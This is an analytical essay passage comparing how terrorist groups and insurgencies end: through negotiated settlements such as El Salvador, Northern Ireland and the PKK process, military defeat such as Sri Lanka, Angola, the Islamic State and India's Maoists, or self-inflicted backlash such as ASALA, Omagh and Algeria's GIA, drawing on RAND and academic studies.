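The talks, sponsored by the United Nations, ran from April 1990 to January 1992. The army was the hardest subject, because the FMLN wanted to abolish it. When the two sides got stuck on this in July 1990, they agreed on human-rights monitoring instead, and the UN sent a preliminary mission before the war ended.

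In September 1991 the FMLN dropped its demand that the army either disband or merge with the guerrilla forces. The government agreed to shrink the army, purge its officers, abolish two internal security forces, and let some guerrillas join a new civilian police. Rebel families could keep land they had occupied during the war. Under the final accords the FMLN accepted a capitalist economy with limited reforms, and the government accepted the FMLN as a political party.

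Both sides then cheated. In December 1992 the UN verified that the FMLN had destroyed or handed over all its weapons, but the following May a hidden arsenal blew up by accident, and the FMLN admitted to another 114 caches in three countries. The weapons it eventually destroyed included 74 surface-to-air missiles. The government moved the two security forces into the army under new names. President Alfredo Cristiani also refused at first to remove all the officers whom a commission had listed, until the UN, the United States and neighbouring countries pressed him.

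The hidden missiles were to be expected given the commitment problem, since the FMLN was keeping some insurance in case the government broke its word. UN inspectors could not prevent the cheating, but they enabled each side to discover it and get some of it corrected without returning to war.

RAND attributes the settlement mainly to the FMLN's goals, which it calls narrow and "policy-oriented". That seems too simple. The FMLN took inspiration from the revolution in neighboring Nicaragua and wanted to abolish the army, so its aims were not obviously modest. They look narrow partly because the FMLN had narrowed them by the time it signed. The army deserves some credit for this, since its resistance convinced the FMLN that it could not take power. The FMLN's offensive likewise convinced the government that it could not win the war.

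### Northern Ireland, 1998

The IRA's aim looked much harder to compromise on, because Northern Ireland could be part of either the United Kingdom or a united Ireland. About 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict over that question.

The Good Friday Agreement separated sovereignty from some of the things people wanted it for. Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom until a majority there voted to leave. Its people could be British citizens, Irish citizens or both. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Ministers from both parts of the island would meet in a joint council.

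All sides made painful concessions in the 1998 Good Friday Agreement. Ireland dropped the territorial claim in its constitution. Britain promised to allow a united Ireland if voters on both sides of the border chose it, and to release prisoners within two years if their groups were on ceasefire. Unionists had to govern alongside Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing. Republicans, the nationalists who had backed the armed campaign, accepted that unity required the consent of a majority in the north, a condition the IRA had spent decades fighting against.

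The British and Irish governments guaranteed the 1998 Good Friday Agreement with a treaty. George Mitchell, a former American senator, had chaired the talks, and a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, led an independent commission on disarmament. Even so, the IRA did not finish disarming until September 2005. For much of that time, unionists had to decide whether to sit in government with a party whose armed wing still had its weapons, and power-sharing broke down repeatedly, partly over this issue.

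Writers disagree about how far the police and army pushed the IRA into talks. They had high-level informers in the IRA, and in May 1987 soldiers ambushed and killed eight of its members at Loughgall. William Matchett, a former police officer, argues in *Secret Victory* (2016) that intelligence work beat the IRA. The historian Thomas Leahy replies in *The Intelligence War against the IRA* (2020) that informers never crippled its strongest rural units and that politics mattered more.

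Matchett's view is hard to reconcile with the huge bombs that the IRA set off in the City of London in 1992 and 1993. But if the IRA was still strong, it is strange that its leaders accepted terms so far short of their aims. Most likely the security forces kept the IRA from winning but did not threaten its survival, which is close to what Zartman meant by a stalemate.

### Jemaah Islamiyah: dissolution without a bargain

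Members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist network in South-East Asia, killed 202 people in Bali in October 2002. Sixteen of the network's senior figures announced in Indonesia on 30 June 2024 that they were dissolving it. They pledged loyalty to the Indonesian state and promised to remove extremist material from the curriculum of its affiliated schools.

Jemaah Islamiyah had a very broad goal, an Islamic state across much of the region, and the Indonesian government conceded none of it. Police had arrested hundreds of members, including the leader, Para Wijayanto, in 2019, and had spent years talking to the prisoners. By 2024 the leaders could hope for little more than saving their schools and getting gentler treatment for their members. A researcher could reasonably count the group's end as a political one or as a success for the police.

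Indonesia still has militants. *Indonesia's new terrorism challenge* (Rasyid, 2026) describes a shift from structured networks to decentralised online subcultures with no leaders who could disband them.

### The PKK: who goes first?

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, and the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. Turkey captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999. The group stopped fighting for about five years, then resumed. Peace talks collapsed in 2015. In February 2025 Öcalan called from prison for an end to the armed struggle, and in May the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband.

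Turkey's parliament voted 468 to 88 on 10 August 2026 to pass a law on the return of PKK fighters, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The law excludes Öcalan and the other senior leaders.

Türkiye's law on PKK disarmament offers members nothing until the group has finished disarming, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The security agencies must first find that the organisation has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council must then confirm the finding. Members will have six months after that to apply to have their prosecutions or sentences deferred for five years, or ten for graver offences. Someone who commits no terrorist offence during the deferral will count as having served the sentence. Deferral is not available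 for intentional killings.

On 8 October the PKK's leadership said its last fighters had left Turkey. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026), a news blog article that relies on the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, notes that nobody has independently counted the fighters or weapons. The National Security Council met on 26 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Security council reaffirms ‘terror-free Türkiye’ commitment* quotes the council's praise for "tangible progress" but reports no finding that the PKK has disarmed. So in early December 2026 the law was in force, but nobody could yet benefit from it.

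The peace process between Turkey and the PKK is a very clear case of the commitment problem. In El Salvador, both sides made their concessions in stages and the UN checked them, but in Turkey the PKK is supposed to make all of its concessions first. Cemil Bayık, one of the PKK's leaders, complained in September that the law does not clearly connect surrendering weapons with a move into democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*. The Kurdish movement also wants Öcalan freed.

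The process also has no outside guarantor. The speaker of parliament, Numan Kurtulmuş, said in October that no foreign state or international organisation needed to monitor it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament*). Parliament instead has its own monitoring committee, which first met on 4 December. Four of its 19 seats were empty because two opposition parties, including the largest, declined to join, according to Bianet's *Parliament sets up committee to monitor Kurdish peace process* (2026).

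Walter's findings give little reason for confidence in an arrangement like this. But Öcalan has more authority over his movement than most rebel leaders, and he wants it to stop fighting. Turkish military pressure had also pushed most of the fighting into northern Iraq before he called for an end to it, so the PKK was giving up a war it had little chance of winning.

### Do talks reward violence?

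Many politicians refuse to negotiate with terrorists because they fear that other groups will copy whatever works. Some evidence supports this fear. Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) found that rebels in African civil wars who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to enter negotiations and won more concessions. Walter's *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) found that ethnic minorities were more likely to demand self-determination if their government had already made concessions to another group.

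Erika Forsberg's *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (2013), however, found that new separatist conflicts did not become more likely when governments made territorial concessions to one separatist group. The two results can both be true, since a minority can demand self-determination without taking up arms. The fear of imitators is reasonable, but the evidence is too mixed to justify a rule against ever negotiating.

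Whether concessions encourage more violence probably depends on what the government concedes. A ransom rewards the kidnappers, and another group can seek one by kidnapping someone else. In El Salvador, the main concessions were elections and a civilian police force. These benefited people who had never fought, and a new group could not easily win them again by planting bombs.

In Northern Ireland, the British government, the Irish government and moderate local parties agreed on power-sharing and a cross-border council at Sunningdale in December 1973. The IRA rejected the deal, and unionist strikers brought it down within months. Seamus Mallon, a nationalist politician who opposed violence, called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners". On the constitutional questions, republicans had gained rather little from 25 more years of killing. It is harder to say that violence brought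 little benefit to the prisoners, more than 400 of whom were freed early, some after only a few years for murder, because they belonged to an armed group that had agreed to stop.

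## The case for military force

Police cannot make arrests in territory that an insurgent army controls. In the early 2000s the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, ran their own courts, police stations and tax offices across much of the north. They had artillery and a small navy. Police would have had to cross a front line to arrest the group's leader, and any villager who helped them would still have had to live under the Tigers afterwards.

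Advocates of military force have in mind groups that hold territory. Such a group can tax residents, conscript their children and train recruits in the open, and arrests elsewhere barely affect it. Only soldiers can take the territory away. Once they have, the survivors must hide and depend on sympathisers like any other clandestine group, and the police can pursue them.

Military victory also avoids the commitment problem, because a government that has destroyed the group's army no longer has to rely on anyone's promises.

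Even a partial victory over rebels can change what they will accept. In the earlier bargaining example, the group's chance of winning fell so far after it gave up its rifles that fighting was no longer worthwhile. A successful offensive can have the same effect.

### When a terrorist group fields an army

Jones and Libicki studied 648 terrorist groups and found that 84 were also fighting insurgencies. These groups tended to be much larger than the rest. Sixty-four of the 84 had at least 1,000 members, compared with 48 of the other 564.

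Half of the 84 groups were still active when the data ended in 2006, and four had splintered. The table compares the remaining 38 with the other groups that ended without splintering.

| How the group ended | Groups in insurgencies | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18 (47 percent) | 96 (42 percent) |
| Victory | 10 (26 percent) | 17 (7 percent) |
| Military force | 8 (21 percent) | 12 (5 percent) |
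| Policing | 2 (5 percent) | 105 (46 percent) |

(The 19 percent for military defeat in the study's summary includes the four splintered groups in the total. On that basis the share that settled is 43 percent, which the summary rounds up to nearly half.)

Police ended almost half of the ordinary terrorist groups but only two of those that had become insurgencies, so the claim that police cannot handle insurgencies is well supported. The claim that armies can handle them has weaker support, because armies destroyed eight insurgent groups while ten others won. The numbers are also small enough that coding a few groups differently would change the comparison.

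Seth Jones later studied 181 insurgencies since the Second World War and found that about three quarters ended in a military victory for one side or the other, according to RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016). The two studies counted different things, which may explain why the earlier one found a settlement rate of nearly half. Jones counted wars instead of groups, and he went back to 1945, so he included many of the colonial wars. He also did not require the rebels to have used terrorism.

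### Winners, losers and sponsors

In RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki looked at what separates winners from losers. They started from a list of 127 insurgencies compiled by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, then dropped some and added newer ones to reach 89. In 2006 RAND analysts answered two rounds of questions about each war. They judged that governments had won 28 and insurgents 26, that 19 had mixed outcomes, such as a government that survived but made concessions, and that 16 were still going on. Of the 73 finished wars, 74 percent ended in victory for one side, which agrees with Jones's later figure.

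Many of the answers were matters of opinion, and the analysts already knew who had won. Knowing that a rebel army collapsed may make it easy to remember the army as incompetent or unpopular. Whether a foreign government was sending it weapons is easier to establish, and the differences on that question were large.

| Outside support for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Government won |
|---|---|---|
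| A foreign state, throughout | 19 | 3 |
| A foreign state, which then stopped | 2 | 8 |
| Only non-state supporters, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 12 |

Connable and Libicki report that insurgents with a state sponsor had 21 wins and 11 losses, and that those whose sponsor withdrew had one win for every four losses. The first count includes the groups whose sponsors withdrew. Without them, it is 19 wins and 3 losses.

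Sponsors may abandon groups that are already losing, in which case the withdrawal is partly a result of defeat. In the Greek civil war, for example, it is hard to tell whether losing a sponsor caused the communist rebels' defeat. Yugoslavia closed its border to them in July 1949, and the government beat them within weeks. But the Greek army had also grown much stronger with American help, and the rebels had begun fighting in large formations, which were easier to attack.

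Of the 26 insurgencies that won, 23 had a sanctuary to retreat to. But sanctuary did not help when the host country merely lacked the means to expel the rebels, which suggests that the host's active support matters more than the sanctuary itself.

Governments with foreign troops fighting on their side won less often than those without. They won four wars and lost five, while governments that fought without outside intervention won 22 and lost 17. This may be partly because governments in serious trouble are the most likely to ask for help. Still, an army's chances seem to depend heavily on who is supplying the other side, and diplomacy may be better able than military force to change that.

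### Reform or coercion?

American military doctrine in the 2000s held that a government beats insurgents by winning over the population with security, services and fairer rule. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and colleagues, 2013) tested this and 23 other ideas on the 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its main comparisons used 59 of these wars, of which governments won 28 and lost 31.

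Every winning government reduced the insurgents' tangible support, meaning recruits, money, weapons, intelligence and sanctuary. The winners also showed commitment and adapted as the insurgents changed, and no losing government did all three.

Paul and his co-authors also separated governments that concentrated on killing and capturing insurgents, which they called the "iron fist" path, from those that paid at least as much attention to the insurgents' motives. Iron-fist governments won 32 percent of the time, and the others won 73 percent. This is strong evidence against relying on force alone, though a government able to offer reforms during a war may have been stronger to begin with.

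Jacqueline Hazelton, an American political scientist, argues that reform gets far too much credit for defeating insurgencies. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), she examined six campaigns that governments won, including several that armies teach as models of winning hearts and minds. By her account, governments won partly by making deals with rival elites, such as warlords, landowners and defecting commanders, who brought fighters and information in return for money or power. They also controlled civilians by force to cut the insurgents off from food and recruits, and attacked the insurgents directly until the insurgents could no longer threaten the state.

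In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food. Hazelton argues that this broke the communist insurgency before political reforms could have had much effect. She also counts El Salvador as a government success because the FMLN never took power, and points out that during the war Salvadoran officers resisted most of the reforms the Americans wanted.

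Hazelton's evidence shows that governments can win without much reform, but it cannot show that coercion usually works, because she chose only campaigns that succeeded. France forced around two million Algerians into camps and still lost Algeria, and Soviet forces drove millions of Afghans out of their country without defeating the rebels. Hazelton does not recommend these methods, and she treats the harm they cause as a reason for outside powers to be wary of joining such wars.

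Her argument and the RAND figures conflict less than they seem to, since cutting off supplies is very important in both. They differ on whether the government must also offer the population something, and the evidence from the following four campaigns is mixed.

### The Tamil Tigers, 2009

The Tamil Tigers began large-scale fighting in 1983 for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Talks failed repeatedly, and a ceasefire Norway brokered in 2002 broke down in 2006, soon after Mahinda Rajapaksa became president. The army took the east by July 2007. It captured the Tigers' capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009, and in May it trapped the last fighters on a strip of coast and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. By then the army had about 200,000 soldiers, while the Tigers had started the final campaign with perhaps 10,000 fighters.

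The group had been losing strength for years before that. In 2004 its eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away, which took several thousand fighters out of the war, and he later helped the government against the group. India had trained Tamil militants in the 1980s, but it banned the Tigers after one of their suicide bombers killed a former prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, in 1991. In 2006 Canada and the European Union also banned them, which made it harder for them to collect money from Tamils abroad. The Sri Lankan navy, using intelligence from India and the United States, sank about eight of the Tigers' large supply ships in 2006 and 2007.

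None of this made the remaining Tigers give up their territory. Soldiers had to take it, and most surrenders came only at the very end. About 12,000 former members then went through government rehabilitation programmes.

Civilians suffered terribly. The Tigers forced hundreds of thousands of people to retreat with them and shot some who tried to leave. The army shelled hospitals and zones where it had told civilians to shelter. A United Nations panel reported in 2011 that it could not rule out as many as 40,000 civilian deaths in the final months, and it attributed most of them to government shelling. The government rejected these findings. After its victory, it held nearly 300,000 survivors in closed camps.

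Connable and Libicki, who were finishing their study as the war ended, thought it would most likely be followed by another five to ten years of negotiations, amnesties and at least one violent splinter group. The forecast was reasonable given past cases, but it was wrong. In 2014 soldiers killed three men whom they accused of trying to revive the Tigers, and no renewed campaign followed. The bombers who killed more than 250 people at Easter 2019 were Islamists with no connection to the Tigers. The army seems to have destroyed the organisation so thoroughly that few people were left to form a splinter group. Tamils' demands for self-government, and for news of relatives who disappeared, are still unmet.

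### UNITA, 2002

UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, fought the government for most of the time between independence in 1975 and 2002. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, was skilled at finding sponsors but had more trouble keeping them. Connable and Libicki count at least a dozen governments that helped him, beginning with China, and say none of them committed fully. South Africa sent troops, and from 1986 the United States sent tens of millions of dollars a year. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the government far more steadily.

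South Africa pulled out of the war under a December 1988 agreement, and American aid ended after a peace deal in 1991. Savimbi lost the first round of an election in 1992 and went back to war. At first he did well without his sponsors, because UNITA controlled diamond fields that earned it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. UNITA soon held about two-thirds of the country. A second peace deal, in 1994, gave it time to rearm, and full-scale war resumed in 1998.

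The government then attacked UNITA's bases and supplies. The UN had banned the sale of arms and fuel to UNITA in 1993 and added an embargo on its diamonds in 1998. In 1997 Angolan troops had helped overthrow governments in both neighbouring Congos, where UNITA had allies and supply routes. The army, funded by oil revenue, captured Savimbi's main bases in the central highlands in late 1999. In the east it drove the rural population into towns and camps so that villagers could not feed the rebels. Soldiers killed Savimbi on 22 February 2002, and his successors signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

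More than 80,000 UNITA fighters came out of the bush, many of them starving. Officials had planned for 50,000. The army had taken away their bases, their food and finally their leader, but it had not killed most of them. The government then offered them an amnesty and a place in legal politics, on terms close to those of 1994. This mix of military defeat and settlement fits Hazelton's account well, since the government cut off the rebels' resources and then made a deal with the remaining elite.

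Angola's civil war killed at least half a million people, many of them through hunger and disease, and drove about four million from their homes. Clearing the countryside made the hunger worse in the war's last two years. But UNITA has never returned to war, and in 2022 it won 44 percent of the vote as the main opposition party.

### The Islamic State, 2019

At its height the Islamic State held about 110,000 square kilometres of Iraq and Syria, with some eight million inhabitants. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014 and proclaimed a caliphate the same month. No state sponsored it, so nobody could end the war by cutting off state support. Its money came from taxes, oil, looting and extortion, which all depended on holding territory.

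An American-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State in the summer of 2014, but Iraqi soldiers, Kurdish forces and local militias did most of the fighting on the ground. About 100,000 of them took part in the campaign for Mosul, which lasted from October 2016 to July 2017, against several thousand defenders. In Syria, the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces took Raqqa in October 2017 and the last village, Baghuz, on 23 March 2019. They said they had lost 11,000 fighters by then.

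In 2016, in RAND's announcement of his book, Seth Jones predicted that the Islamic State's cruelty to civilians would destroy its local support and lead to its demise. That cruelty helped unite a wide range of enemies against the group, but people under its rule could do little on their own. When the Shaitat, a tribe in eastern Syria, rebelled in August 2014, the Islamic State killed at least 700 of them and kept control. Turkey tightened its border, which slowed the arrival of foreign recruits, and air strikes cut the group's oil income. These measures weakened it, but ground troops still had to retake the cities street by street.

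The Associated Press estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians died in the battle for Mosul. It attributed about a third of the deaths to Iraqi and coalition bombardment and another third to the Islamic State, and could not tell who had caused the rest. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars found that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians in Raqqa.

The caliphate has not come back, but Islamic State survived the loss of its territory. It had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which its enemies had reduced to a remnant a few years before the caliphate, so its leaders knew how to live underground. By American commanders' count, it claimed 153 attacks in Iraq and Syria in the first half of 2024, about twice the previous year's rate. That March its Afghan branch killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. In December 2025 a gunman whom American officials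 linked to the group killed two American soldiers and their interpreter near Palmyra, Syria.

The armies took back cities and freed millions of people from the group's rule, which are tasks soldiers are expected to do well. Finding the remaining cells was work for police and intelligence services, and some of those cells were in countries where the coalition had never fought.

### India's Maoists, 2026

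India's Maoists are also called Naxalites, after Naxalbari, the village in West Bengal where a peasant revolt began in 1967. Several factions merged in 2004 to form the Communist Party of India (Maoist), which recruited heavily among poor tribal communities in the forests of central India. By 2010, Maoist violence affected 96 districts. In August 2024, the home minister, Amit Shah, promised to end the insurgency by 31 March 2026.

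*End of the Red Corridor* (Srivastava, 2026), an admiring account of the government's campaign, reports that the number of affected districts fell from 96 in 2010 to 38 in 2024. The comparison is loose because 96 counts districts with violence, while the official list of affected districts had 126. The decline was large on either measure, and most of it came before Shah set his deadline.

The government kept the army out of combat, though the army lent equipment. Paramilitary police, commando units and state forces did the fighting. One of these forces, the District Reserve Guard, recruited local people and former Maoists who knew the forests and their old comrades. In May 2025 government forces killed the party's general secretary, Nambala Keshava Rao. Researchers compiling a dataset could classify the campaign as military force or as policing, though its methods looked much more like war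 than detective work.

More Maoists surrendered than were killed. Srivastava reports that senior members who surrendered received up to 500,000 rupees, a monthly stipend of 10,000 rupees for three years, and help with housing and work. Radio stations broadcast the stories of former fighters in tribal languages. By mid-October 2025 the government had counted 312 Maoists killed that year, 836 arrested and 1,639 surrendered. A senior leader, Mallojula Venugopal Rao, surrendered that month with about 60 others, and some 200 more followed within days. The offers had existed for years, so the sudden rise in surrenders was probably due in large part to the offensive, which had made staying in the forest so dangerous.

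Roads and phone masts also mattered, because roads let police reach villages the Maoists had controlled and masts made it easier for informants to call the police. The government also credits welfare programmes, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the police camps set up at about the same time.

By official counts, the Maoists killed more than 8,000 civilians and members of the security forces after 2004. State violence also hurt many villagers. From 2005, Salwa Judum, a militia backed by the Chhattisgarh state government, burned villages and drove tens of thousands of people from their homes, until the Supreme Court ordered it to disband in 2011. Police killed 17 people at Sarkeguda in 2012 and called them Maoists, but a judicial inquiry found no evidence that they were. Rights groups have made similar complaints about some killings in the recent offensive.

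Prime Minister Narendra Modi says the government met its deadline. On 31 October, he said that by March no district was still affected by Naxalism (IANS, *‘No Naxal-affected district left’*, 2026). On 15 November, he declared that Naxalism had ended in India (Suryawanshi, *PM Modi declares India free from Naxalism*, 2026). He repeated the claim in a social media post on 6 December (IANS, *PM Modi's year-end card hails 'zero' Maoist-affected districts after 60-year wait*, 2026).

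The Maoists have clearly lost most of their leaders, fighters and territory. The figure of zero is less certain, because the government itself decides which districts count as affected. Even Srivastava, writing in late June, nearly three months after the deadline, described a Maoist-free India as "well within reach", which suggests that some work remained. It is also very early to say that the violence will not return. The authorities had crushed the first Naxalite movement by 1972, but its survivors spent the next decade rebuilding in the countryside of Andhra Pradesh and Bihar.

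## The case that groups defeat themselves

Some groups fall apart with little help from the government. The Weather Underground, an American group that bombed public buildings to protest against the Vietnam War, hid so well that the FBI never caught most of its leaders. The war ended in 1975, the members quarrelled over what to do next, and in 1977 they began turning themselves in.

Crenshaw and Cronin both give this kind of failure an important place in their schemes, though Cronin notes in CTC Sentinel that police pressure is usually why a group loses touch with the people it claims to represent. But on this view, the group's own weaknesses and mistakes cause much of the damage, and a government can gain a great deal by letting that happen.

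### Burnout, feuds and missing heirs

According to a research summary in Peace Science Digest, people who leave terrorist groups mostly do so because they are disappointed with the group's leaders, strategy, other members or daily routine, and to some extent because they are worn out. Losing faith in the ideology is a less common reason. A group can therefore lose members even while its cause stays popular.

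A group that loses a fifth of its members and gains 20 recruits each year will settle at about 100 members, because at that size losses equal gains. If recruitment halves, the group will shrink towards 50. If the loss rate also doubles, it will shrink towards 25, which may be too few to rent flats, move money and carry out attacks.

Feuds can empty a group much faster. In the winter of 1971–72 the United Red Army, a Japanese group of about 30 people, held "self-criticism" sessions in its mountain hideouts. The leaders had members beaten or tied up in the cold, and 12 died. Police caught the survivors in February 1972. A researcher who had to pick one cause for the group's end could easily credit the police, even though the group had already killed over a third of its own members.

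Leonard Weinberg and Arie Perliger, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, found that relatively few groups ended because they fragmented or failed to win over a new generation. But Cronin criticised their tally for giving each group a single cause, which would hide many cases like the United Red Army. The true share of such endings is probably higher than they found, though nobody knows by how much.

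### How backlash works

Backlash begins when an attack kills people the group's supporters identify with. These may be neighbours, children, members of the same faith, or strangers whose deaths publicly shame the supporters.

Supporters are likely to withdraw money and shelter first, because they can do so at little risk. A shopkeeper can claim that business is bad, and a cousin can claim that the spare room is taken. Informing on the group is far more dangerous, so people tend to wait until someone can protect them. The group may then kill suspected informers and extort the money that people used to donate, which gives the community more reasons to hate it. Members with doubts leave, and those who remain are more willing to kill civilians.

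Any of these steps can fail. Supporters may refuse to believe that the group was responsible, blame the government for provoking it, or be too frightened to act.

In 1993, the Egyptian group led by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, tried to blow up the prime minister and killed a schoolgirl instead. Egyptians were appalled, and the government went on to destroy much of the group. In 2005, al-Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, warning him how ordinary Muslims would see his killings. Cronin interprets the letter as reflecting al-Zawahiri's experience of the backlash in Egypt.

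It is odd that groups keep provoking backlash if it is so dangerous. Some atrocities are accidents. Another reason, Abrahms argued in the roundtable by Alterman and colleagues, is that people join mainly for excitement and close company, so an attack that hurts the cause can still raise morale and attract recruits. Cronin replied that both this theory and the rival theory that groups pursue political aims take too little account of the audience.

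### The Orly bombing

On 15 July 1983 a bomb planted by the Armenian Secret Army for the Liberation of Armenia (ASALA) went off early beside the Turkish Airlines counter at Orly Airport, near Paris. It killed eight people, only two of them Turkish, and wounded more than 50. ASALA wanted Turkey to recognise the genocide of 1915, pay reparations and give up the historic Armenian lands. It depended on money and goodwill from Armenians abroad.

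ASALA also had a rival, the Justice Commandos of the Armenian Genocide (JCAG), which belonged to an older Armenian party that feared losing its young people to ASALA. JCAG mostly shot Turkish diplomats at close range and hit few bystanders.

In *Sudden desistance from terrorism*, Dugan, Huang and colleagues (2008) tested whether Orly was the turning point for both groups. For each attack from 1975 to 1988, they measured how many days passed before the same group struck again. They estimated how the chance of another attack changed from year to year, before and after Orly, while controlling for casualties. The last two rows of the table show their estimates converted to percentages.

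| | ASALA | JCAG |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 192 | 48 |
| Deaths | 66 | 40 |
| Injuries | 445 | 26 |
| Share of attacks on non-Turkish targets | 61 percent | 25 percent |
| Busiest year | 1981 (46 attacks) | 1980 (15 attacks) |
| Yearly change in the chance of another attack, before Orly | up 11 percent | up 24 percent |
| Yearly change after Orly | down 34 percent | down 91 percent |

The choice of victims seemed to matter too. Before Orly, ASALA struck again sooner after attacking non-Turks than after attacking Turks. After Orly, the pattern reversed. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the main result, because it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

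The timing is a bigger problem, because both groups' attacks began to decline before the Orly bombing. ASALA's fell from 46 in 1981 to 25 in 1982, and JCAG's fell from 15 in 1980 to one in 1981. Israel's invasion of Lebanon in June 1982 had also driven ASALA out of its base in Beirut. When Dugan and colleagues used that date as the turning point instead, they got nearly identical results. Their model shows that the campaigns rose and then collapsed, but it can't show that Orly caused the collapse.

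The argument that ASALA defeated itself with the Orly bombing therefore depends on how Armenians reacted. In April 1982, about 5,000 French Armenians demonstrated in support of arrested ASALA members, some displaying the group's flags. After Orly, Armenian organisations in France that had sympathised with ASALA openly condemned the bombing. Monte Melkonian, a senior member, broke away and later called the group worse than a gang, though by then he was leading a rival faction.

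Some of the condemnation may have been self-protection. French police arrested more than 50 Armenian activists, only two or three of whom had any link to ASALA, and Armenians in France faced racist abuse. Condemning the group for self-protection would still be a kind of backlash, but it would depend on how police and neighbours treated Armenians as well as on moral disgust.

Gunn (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of ASALA and Armenian Revolutionary Federation Terrorism*, describes the diaspora's support as steadfast and argues that the campaigns ended after the two groups turned on each other and depleted their own ranks. Dugan and colleagues also describe the feud, but see it as another reason Armenians lost patience.

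ASALA was already in decline, and the Orly attack probably ended its hopes of recovering. The attack explains JCAG's decline less well, since JCAG killed more people in 1983 than in any other year and went on killing diplomats until November 1986. Dugan and colleagues think Armenians came to reject terrorism in general, including carefully targeted attacks. That is plausible, but they have no polls or donation records to confirm it.

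### Luxor and Omagh

On 17 November 1997, six gunmen from Egypt's Islamic Group killed 58 foreign tourists and four Egyptians at a temple near Luxor. Tourists stayed away afterwards, and many local people who depended on tourism lost their income. The Islamic Group never carried out another major attack. In March 1999 its leaders committed to a ceasefire, and in 2002 they published books explaining why their violence had been wrong.

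The imprisoned leaders of Egypt's al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya had already called for a ceasefire in July 1997, four months before the Luxor massacre, and the police had jailed thousands of members. The gunmen belonged to a faction that wanted to keep fighting. The massacre seems to have discredited that faction and settled an argument that the ceasefire's supporters might have won anyway. Good evidence about public opinion is scarce, since Egypt had little independent polling, and the prisoners who wrote the group's books renouncing violence had good reason to please their jailers.

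In May 1998, 71 percent of voters in Northern Ireland and 94 percent in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement. On 15 August the Real IRA, a small group that rejected the agreement, left a car bomb in the town of Omagh. Its telephone warnings were so misleading that police moved people towards the bomb. The explosion killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins.

Sinn Féin's leader, Gerry Adams, condemned the bombing without his usual qualifications. People in Dundalk, the border town where the Real IRA's leader lived, protested against him. Within weeks the group called a ceasefire.

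By 2000 the Real IRA was bombing again, and in 2009 it shot dead two British soldiers. Public revulsion did not give prosecutors the evidence they needed, and in 2007 a judge acquitted the only man tried for the Omagh murders. Omagh helped keep the group small and isolated but did not end it, perhaps because the few people still willing to shelter it had already decided to ignore public opinion.

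### Algeria's Armed Islamic Group

In January 1992, Algeria's army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and a civil war followed. The Armed Islamic Group, known by its French initials GIA, became the most brutal of the rebel forces. It murdered journalists, teachers, foreigners and rival Islamists. In 1997 attackers massacred whole villages, including people who had once supported the rebels. By most outside estimates, they killed more than 200 people in one night at Bentalha, near Algiers.

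The GIA's allies had begun to desert it before the worst massacres. In 1996 al-Zawahiri's group and several foreign jihadists who had promoted the GIA publicly withdrew their support, largely because it was killing fellow Islamists. Villagers joined militias armed by the government. In 1998 Hassan Hattab, a GIA commander, founded a separate organisation that promised to spare civilians. The GIA dwindled, and soldiers killed its leader in 2002.

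These desertions are better evidence than opinion polls would be, because people were risking their lives. It is harder to establish who carried out the massacres. John Schindler, a former American intelligence officer, argues in the roundtable by Alterman and colleagues that Algerian military intelligence had deeply penetrated the GIA, and that its agents, including some of the GIA's top commanders, organised massacres to discredit the group. He relies partly on the testimony of a former intelligence colonel.

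Cronin replied that she did mention these suspicions in her book. She noted, for example, that massacres had happened close to barracks and that soldiers had neither stepped in nor chased the killers. She said that examining the suspicions further would not have changed her conclusions.

She is right that Algerians could turn against the GIA whoever was giving the orders. But if Schindler is correct, the GIA did not simply defeat itself, because the state sacrificed hundreds of its own citizens to turn the public against the group.

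### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the tribes of Anbar

In the summer of 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq was winning in Anbar, a mostly Sunni province west of Baghdad. An American Marine intelligence assessment that August described it as the dominant force there. It had taken over smuggling routes that some tribes depended on, and it murdered sheikhs who resisted. In August it killed another sheikh and hid his body so that his family could not give him a prompt Muslim burial.

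In September 2006 a group of sheikhs led by Abdul Sattar Abu Risha announced that they would fight al-Qaeda alongside the Americans. Thousands of tribesmen joined the police. General David Petraeus, the American commander, told Congress a year later that monthly attacks in Anbar had fallen from about 1,350 in October 2006 to just over 200 in August 2007.

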